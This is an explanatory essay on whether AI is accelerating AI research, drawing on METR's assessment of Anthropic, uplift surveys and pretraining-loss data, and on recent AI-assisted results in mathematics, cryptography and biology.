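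Models get mixed results on company work even when the goal is clear. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took a day to finish a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. On OpenAI's internal database migrations, Fable 5 scored 50.3%, Fable 5.1 57.8% and GPT-6 Astra 63.9%. A company could save a lot of labour with such a model and still need engineers to find and fix its failures.

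*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical gain in coding between April and December 2025 came not from the models but from harnesses such as Claude Code, the software that lets a model edit files and run commands. Developers can improve a harness in weeks, so users may see a sudden leap that nobody could have predicted from benchmarks of the model.

### Is the trend Anthropic's alone?

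Other companies have kept up. When Lee compared them, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the ECI but trailed it by 164 to 167 on Epoch's index for software engineering. But OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering, and in its own results Astra beats Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and FrontierCode. OpenAI chose those benchmarks, and on FrontierCode it gave Astra extra instructions to write clean code that a project could accept. Epoch's ranking is probably fairer, though Fable 5.1's 3-point lead is small.

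By 23 October, Opus 5.5 and Astra were tied for first place at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1 at 166. The 3-point gap is about two months of progress at the usual pace. Any company's system would count toward Anthropic's forecast, so at least three companies have a serious chance of fulfilling it.

However, progress at the frontier as a whole has not sped up on Epoch's index. The top score rose from 130 to 150 over a little under 14 months, ending with GPT-5. If Epoch still sets GPT-5 at 150, the top score then rose another 19 points in the 13 months to GPT-6 Astra, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) published results on 9 September. That is almost exactly the same rate, but the milestone timeline required progress to become several times faster over that year.

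## Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up AI research a good deal, at least at Anthropic. METR studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, mainly because of AI. This estimate is probably the best evidence so far for the early-2027 date. But most other measurements suggest that AI helps individual researchers less than the estimate seems to require, and Anthropic kept most of METR's key evidence out of the public version.

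### Code share, uplift and acceleration

People answer this question with three measures. One is the share of code that AI writes. Another is uplift, or how many times faster people work with AI than without it. The third is AI R&D acceleration, or how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. Only acceleration directly affects when powerful AI arrives, and it is usually much smaller than uplift because research includes many steps that faster engineers can't shorten.

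Greenblatt guessed in November 2025 that engineers working 10 times faster would speed up AI progress by about 70%. Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Engineers spend 46 days building and fixing software, including 15 typing code. The other 54 days go to waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, deciding what to try, and interpreting the results. If only the engineering went 10 times faster, the project would still take about 59 days.

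| | Engineering | Everything else | Total | Uplift to engineers | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 46 days | 54 days | 100 days | 1 | 1 |
| AI writes 90% of the code | 36 days | 54 days | 90 days | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Engineers work 10 times faster | 4.6 days | 54 days | 58.6 days | 10 | 1.7 |
| Engineering takes no time | 0 days | 54 days | 54 days | – | 1.85 |

In the second row, AI saves 13.5 days of typing, but engineers spend 3.5 extra days checking its work. The 46-day figure reproduces Greenblatt's guess, and the other figures are invented. Still, the second row is close to his estimate for the real world in October 2025, with engineers 1.3 times faster and research at most 1.1 times faster.

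Real research is more flexible than this. When engineering takes less time, researchers can run more small experiments, or make their software efficient enough to fit more experiments on the same chips. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. The limit of 1.85 is therefore not strict. The 54 days would also shrink if AI became good at choosing experiments.

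### How much of the code does AI write?

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, which meant by September 2025 at the latest. Before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that the figure was more than 80% by May 2026. The company would presumably have said so if it had passed 90%. In August, Anthropic wrote only that Claude produced a "large majority" of merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

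Eight months after the deadline, the prediction had not clearly come true even at Amodei's own company. When he told Patel in February that it had, he may have been using a different count, such as one that includes code that engineers generate and throw away. He was right about the direction. Going from a few per cent to 80% in fifteen months is a huge change in how programmers work, but it is weak evidence of how fast they work.

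The amount of code per engineer is a slightly better measure of whether AI is speeding up research. At Anthropic it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code is work that no one would have done by hand, so it did not save any labour. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

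Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July that the eightfold increase is informative anyway. If each line of code is as good and concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. As a rough illustration, if coding and other work matter equally to a researcher's output, and the researcher keeps splitting their time equally between them, eight times as much code multiplies total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

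The estimate depends most on the assumption about code quality. If Claude takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the uplift falls to 2. Anthropic's staff do not fully agree on whether Claude's code is as good as theirs, but many thought it was worse in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. METR published the argument as Kwa's own opinion and noted that some colleagues disagree and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

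### Asking people, and timing them

Anthropic's staff have reported growing gains. In November 2025, heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of over 3, according to a LessWrong post by wunan. In March 2026, the median uplift with Mythos Preview was 4 in the poll of 130 research staff. By October, staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls put their uplift with the company's best internal model at about 12 on average.

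These numbers may overstate how much AI speeds up research. In a METR trial in the first half of 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower, and a sceptic replying to wunan cited the trial as a sign that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The question is also ambiguous, because producing four times as much isn't four times as valuable if three quarters of the output is of little value. In the Redwood Research post about the March figure, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times faster.

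In a METR (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. On one wording of the value question, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If they are right, uplift is growing steadily but is still far below 12 times.

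Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 Risk Report to help argue that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found the survey too small and its answer options too coarse. It also objected to the framing and to Anthropic's summary, which counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

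Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe three problems with METR's second attempt to measure the speed-up directly in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. By late 2025, many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. Those who rely on AI most are probably the ones it helps most, so losing them would make the results understate the speed-up. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who signed up, and task times became unreliable when developers had several agents working at once.

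*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot published on 30 November, got round the refusals by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning them to Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular use). The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

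That is a large gain between two models released four months apart, and it comes from a randomised comparison rather than people's impressions. But the comparison is with another AI, so it doesn't show how much faster people are than when working alone. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.4 times faster at such work than working alone, Fable 5 would make them about 2.5 times faster. Making a program run faster is close to an ideal task for AI because every attempt can be timed. The difference between the models may be much smaller on research where nobody knows straight away whether an idea worked.

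### Experiments and judgement

Speeding up engineers does not shorten the other 54 days in the example. Anthropic's own data suggest that AI has begun to help with that part too, though less than with code.

AI is already very good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

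In another test, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

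Choosing the next step is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, then showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged whether each model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Opus 4.5's suggestions were judged better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. The researchers' choices were already known to be poor, so beating them about half the time isn't impressive, and with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. The results suggest that Claude's judgement is improving but don't show that it matches a researcher's, and Anthropic wrote that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

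### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of this is about parts of the research process. METR tried to measure the output, which is how fast Anthropic's models improve.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but accepts free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

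On 5 November METR reported that most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the models were improving at nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own index, AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the estimate includes models that Anthropic never released.

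Including those unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published shortly before, to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. He thinks the internal models make that explanation untenable. But there may be fewer independent data points than appear on the chart. dprkay noticed that two of the internal models share their dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points differently, and inferred that they are versions of the same underlying model.

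The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from about 1.9 for Anthropic alone to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Epoch AI's own index shows roughly no acceleration for the public frontier.

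For the early-2027 forecast, how fast the frontier is advancing matters more than how fast Anthropic's own models are improving, because a company that is behind can improve quickly by catching up without bringing powerful AI any closer. In Anthropic's favour, Epoch's index leaves out unreleased models, so progress at the frontier might be speeding up inside the companies before it shows in public.

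### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier speed-up in April 2024, when the top score on its index began rising 90% faster. That was roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and AI was doing very little research then. METR therefore had to rule out ordinary explanations for the later one.

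*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasises that faster growth in training compute was confidently ruled out as a cause of the acceleration. Other causes were harder to exclude. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about how much AI contributed. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

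If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. With the AECI figure of 1.9 instead of a doubling, AI's factor would be 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. At the ends of METR's plausible range, 1.3 and 3, it would be about 1.2 and 2.6.

Readers have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid speeding up other developers. Mowshowitz points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most want to check because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions make them harder to verify. METR deserves some trust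 because it controlled its own methods and its staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But the 80% is still a subjective guess based on evidence that can be interpreted in several ways.

### What Anthropic had said in August

Three months earlier, in its Risk Report of 14 August, Anthropic had given a lower figure, writing that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it than before, partly because its best task-based tests had saturated.

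The company was less sure in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

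The August statement and METR's estimate are closer than they look. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared progress in 2026 with an earlier period and counted every cause. METR attributed a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 to AI, which is below 2. But AI was already helping a little before October 2025, perhaps by a factor of 1.1, so the factor compared with no AI at all would be about 1.9 to 2, roughly what Anthropic had written in private.

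The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more compute or other inputs. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

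### Pretraining at OpenAI

Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that Anthropic is not a special case, although the industry-wide figure of 1.4 raises that possibility. On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability p to each token, or small piece of text, that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI used its own code as the test text.

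In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Ten months at the new rate would lower loss as much as almost six years at the old one.

Scaling laws normally predict a slowdown. In the usual form, loss = E + A / C^α, where C is training compute, E is a floor that no model can get below, and A and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss that remains above the floor. If the loss starts 100 units above the floor and the first increase removes 10, the second removes 9 and the third about 8. To get a sevenfold speed-up instead, OpenAI must have scaled up compute much more sharply than before, or found much better algorithms or data.

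The record does not show which of these it was, or how much AI contributed. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so it expects the larger effect to come later. The choice of test text may also be a problem. AI now writes much of the code at the leading companies, and if OpenAI's test includes code that its own models wrote, later models may predict that code better for that reason alone.

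Loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean that models get better at useful work seven times faster. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable, and that companies could easily game it. The best public models show no such speed-up on Epoch's index. But models reach the public months after pretraining, so some of the gain may not have appeared there yet. The faster fall in loss is therefore better evidence about the first half of 2027 than about 2026.

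### Do the estimates fit together?

Cotra asked how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. She noted that capabilities grow through both more training compute and better algorithms. Faster research speeds up only the second, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so making researchers four times faster only doubles the rate at which they find better algorithms. If A is the acceleration that AI causes and s is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, then:

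uplift needed = (1 + (A − 1) / s)²

For A = 2 and s = 1/2, this gives (1 + 2)² = 9.

| AI-caused acceleration | Half of progress from algorithms | Two thirds | Four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 (METR's figure for all developers, 80% due to AI) | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1.75 (METR's figure for Anthropic, 80% due to AI) | 6.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 2 (Cotra's case) | 9.0 | 6.3 | 5.1 |

Cotra gives a range of about 4 to 9 times, then raises it to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and researchers then need more and more help to keep up the pace. She notes that this is consistent with the 12 times in Anthropic's Slack polls, though METR considered those polls very loose evidence.

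Which column applies depends on how much progress comes from algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year over the same period, algorithms would account for a little over half of the progress. Kaplan's post supports a column further to the right. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability gains in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated.

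If Kaplan is right, researchers need less uplift to explain METR's result, and automating algorithmic research would speed up most of what drives progress. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with a low total for training, since a company can use far more of it on experiments than on the final run. The importance of compute also means that the 54 days of waiting and deciding in the example remain.

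The top row agrees well with Kwa's argument and with the rough figure of 2.5 from METR's pilot. The middle row requires an uplift of about 4 to 6, which only the staff polls support. Either METR's figure for Anthropic is somewhat too high, or AI helps with research in ways that a study of one coding task can't measure, or the newest internal models are much more useful than Fable 5 was. The last explanation is plausible because the pilot compared models from February and June, while METR's assessment ran until the end of October. The evidence makes it hard to rule out a true acceleration of around 1.5 due to AI.

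### Comparing this with the milestones

The last column of this table gives the speed-up of research engineers in Greenblatt's milestone timeline. The figure of about 5 is for September 2026, or for mid-November if the timeline is stretched to end on 1 July 2027.

| Evidence | When | Uplift it suggests | Milestone for that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 1.75 | 1.8 |
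| Kwa's argument from the amount of code | April to June 2026 | More than 2 | Almost 3 by June |
| METR's pilot, if Opus 4.6 gave 1.4 | Model released in June 2026 | About 2.5 | Almost 3 |
| METR's assessment, all developers | October 2026 | 2.0 to 2.7 | About 5 |
| METR's assessment, Anthropic | October 2026 | 3.8 to 6.3 | About 5 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | October 2026 | 12 | About 5 |

The rows from METR's assessment cover all research labour, while the milestones cover only engineers, for whom the uplift is probably higher. Even so, AI looks closer to the timeline here than it does on task length. It was about on schedule in the spring and not far behind in June. By October it was either still on schedule or about five months late, depending on which of METR's figures is right.

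Uplift can grow faster than task length because an engineer can give ten small jobs to ten agents and get a lot done in a day, even if none of the agents could finish a two-week project. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, yet its researchers clearly find them valuable. This kind of help can raise uplift to 3 or 5, but engineers still have to divide up the work and check it.

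Greenblatt's forecast for this year has turned out too low. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, but METR's figures for Anthropic imply 1.7 to 1.8 times. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt wrote that AI might speed up research engineering by around 2 times by early 2027.

The next milestone, full automation, is much harder. In the timeline, AI fully automates research engineering in December 2026, or early March 2027 in the stretched version, and all of AI R&D in February 2027. Staff described early signs of autonomous work in some parts of model training, but METR found that AI mostly helps people do research. METR also doubts that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI R&D. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and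 plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year, about ten months after the timeline's date for automating all of AI R&D.

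## Does AI match leading researchers in mathematics and science?

AI can now prove theorems that the world's best mathematicians had failed to prove, often from a single prompt. There is much less evidence that it matches leading researchers in sciences that require experiments. Mathematics is also only one of the five fields in Anthropic's definition of powerful AI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Until November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the prime numbers, which get rarer as numbers get larger but follow no obvious pattern (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are below any number x with a formula. The formula's error depends on the points where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter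 all lie in a vertical strip, and Riemann conjectured that they lie on its centre line. If so, the error is about as small as it could be.

Howlett writes in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that in August Claude made progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis. On 6 October, OpenAI published a proof that there are no zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had previously excluded more than a narrowing sliver.

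There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below x = 10^24. OpenAI's October result limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), which is 10^21, or about 5% of the primes. The full hypothesis would limit it to roughly the square root of x, which is 10^12, or about one prime in 18 billion.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The code was 17 million lines long, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

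The maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several independent checking programs then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

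According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent AI proofs, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for months, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Powerful AI has to work alone, so OpenAI's less famous results are better evidence for Anthropic's forecast.

### OpenAI's October release

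OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company wrote that by 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow (one of the seven Millennium Prize problems) and more than 100 other long-standing problems. Four months earlier, an OpenAI model had made news by disproving one conjecture in geometry.

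On 6 October, OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. Most came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result. The model tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on around one in eleven. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, which is still far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

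OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, 42% had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues call this normal for mathematics at this level. They rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the closest thing mathematics has to a Nobel Prize.

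One of the 372 problems was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers. One example is the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best split is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A standard fast method guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and it has similar consequences for many other problems.

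Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the AI's construction completely new and called it "alien craziness". Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted her in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). So the model did more than tidy up an approach that people had nearly finished. The construction also had a Lean proof, so its strangeness was no reason to doubt it.

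On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. The proof gives a firmer mathematical basis to a theory physicists had relied on for decades, but it makes no new predictions.

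### One proof in detail

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns whether quantum computers can have a huge advantage over ordinary ones on random inputs. Quantum computers are known to be enormously faster at some tasks, such as factoring large numbers, but these tasks usually have a hidden pattern to exploit, which random inputs almost never have.

Suppose a quantum algorithm reads a long string of bits T times to answer a yes-or-no question about it. Researchers showed in 1998 that its chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with degree at most 2T. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial of degree d has values between 0 and 1 and varies a reasonable amount, then at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. A bit's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when you flip that bit.

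If that is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one:

1. Find a bit with a noticeable influence and read it.
2. Put its value into the polynomial, which gives a simpler polynomial.
3. Repeat until no remaining bit matters much. The polynomial is then nearly constant, and its value is the chance that the quantum computer would answer yes.

For example, take p = x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)x₃. Flipping any one of the three bits changes p half the time. If you read x₁ and it is 1, then p equals x₂, so you can read x₂ and skip x₃. With a real algorithm, the string could have billions of bits, but the ordinary computer would need to read only a number of them that grows as a fixed power of T. The method works for most inputs.

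In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using a non-public Anthropic model (PSI, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) gives the influence in PSI's theorem as at least about 1/d⁶. The result rules out one possible kind of quantum speed-up, which most experts already doubted, and does not affect the known ones.

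The system found a complete proof on the third day of its run. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), AI wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean proof, and a PSI researcher reviewed the paper. Specialists had spent years on the problem, and some had built whole research programmes around it. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have solved it eventually.

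But Aaronson and Ambainis had noticed that answering a question about polynomials would settle a question about quantum computers. Leading researchers' work also includes noticing such connections, which the AI was not asked to do.

| Result | Announced in 2026 | AI used | What people contributed | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | 6 October | OpenAI's internal model | The problem, and probably little else | Lean |
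| Yang–Mills existence | 26 October | An OpenAI model | Earlier work behind the proof | Computer check and five outside experts |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | 6 November | A non-public Anthropic model in PSI's system | The research system and a review of the paper | Lean and outside experts |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Claude | Months of expert guidance | Lean and several independent checkers |

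### What is still open

The best-known open problem in computer science is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic version, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Two days later, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far" (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). This is a hunch, but he has studied the problem for decades.

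The other half of the Yang–Mills problem was also still open in late November, as were two more Millennium Prize problems, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. OpenAI had published partial results on both conjectures.

The search for high-rank elliptic curves shows a different kind of limit, because AI has only made people faster at a method they already had. Elliptic curves are equations such as y² = x³ − 2, and a curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that these searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody, human or AI, has settled whether there is a maximum rank.

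However, open problems are a poor guide to what AI can't do, because they keep getting solved. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that professional-level forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

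### Proofs that nobody understands

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, so AI has not really proved these results. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

Anthropic's definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, and an ugly proof still seems to count. But great mathematicians also explain ideas so that others can use them, and the models are clearly worse at that. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI.

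This gap may close quickly. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that five days after Alpöge's announcement, a team at Anthropic used Claude to shorten his proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, though it still assumes thirteen of the key steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts made sense of OpenAI's October result on the zeta function within two weeks.

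### Cryptography

HAWK was a candidate for a new US digital signature standard, designed to stay secure against quantum computers. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

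The attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had deployed it yet, so no one's data was at risk. The quick withdrawal is good evidence that the attack was real and that expert reviewers had missed it.

In October, an internal Claude model also found where the "seed" numbers behind widely used US cryptography standards came from, in less than half an hour. People had wondered about this for years. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

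These are impressive discoveries outside pure mathematics, but as with proofs, anyone can check them, in this case by running the attack or recomputing the numbers.

### Biology and medicine

In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the one behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The agents ran for a combined total of about 20,000 hours, which is how many hours one person works in ten years.

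Researchers at the University of Copenhagen had been working on something similar and had shared their unpublished work with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research there, told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

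If Mestre is right about the guidance, the discovery is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. It is still useful evidence that in a few hours agents can find something specialists consider worth publishing.

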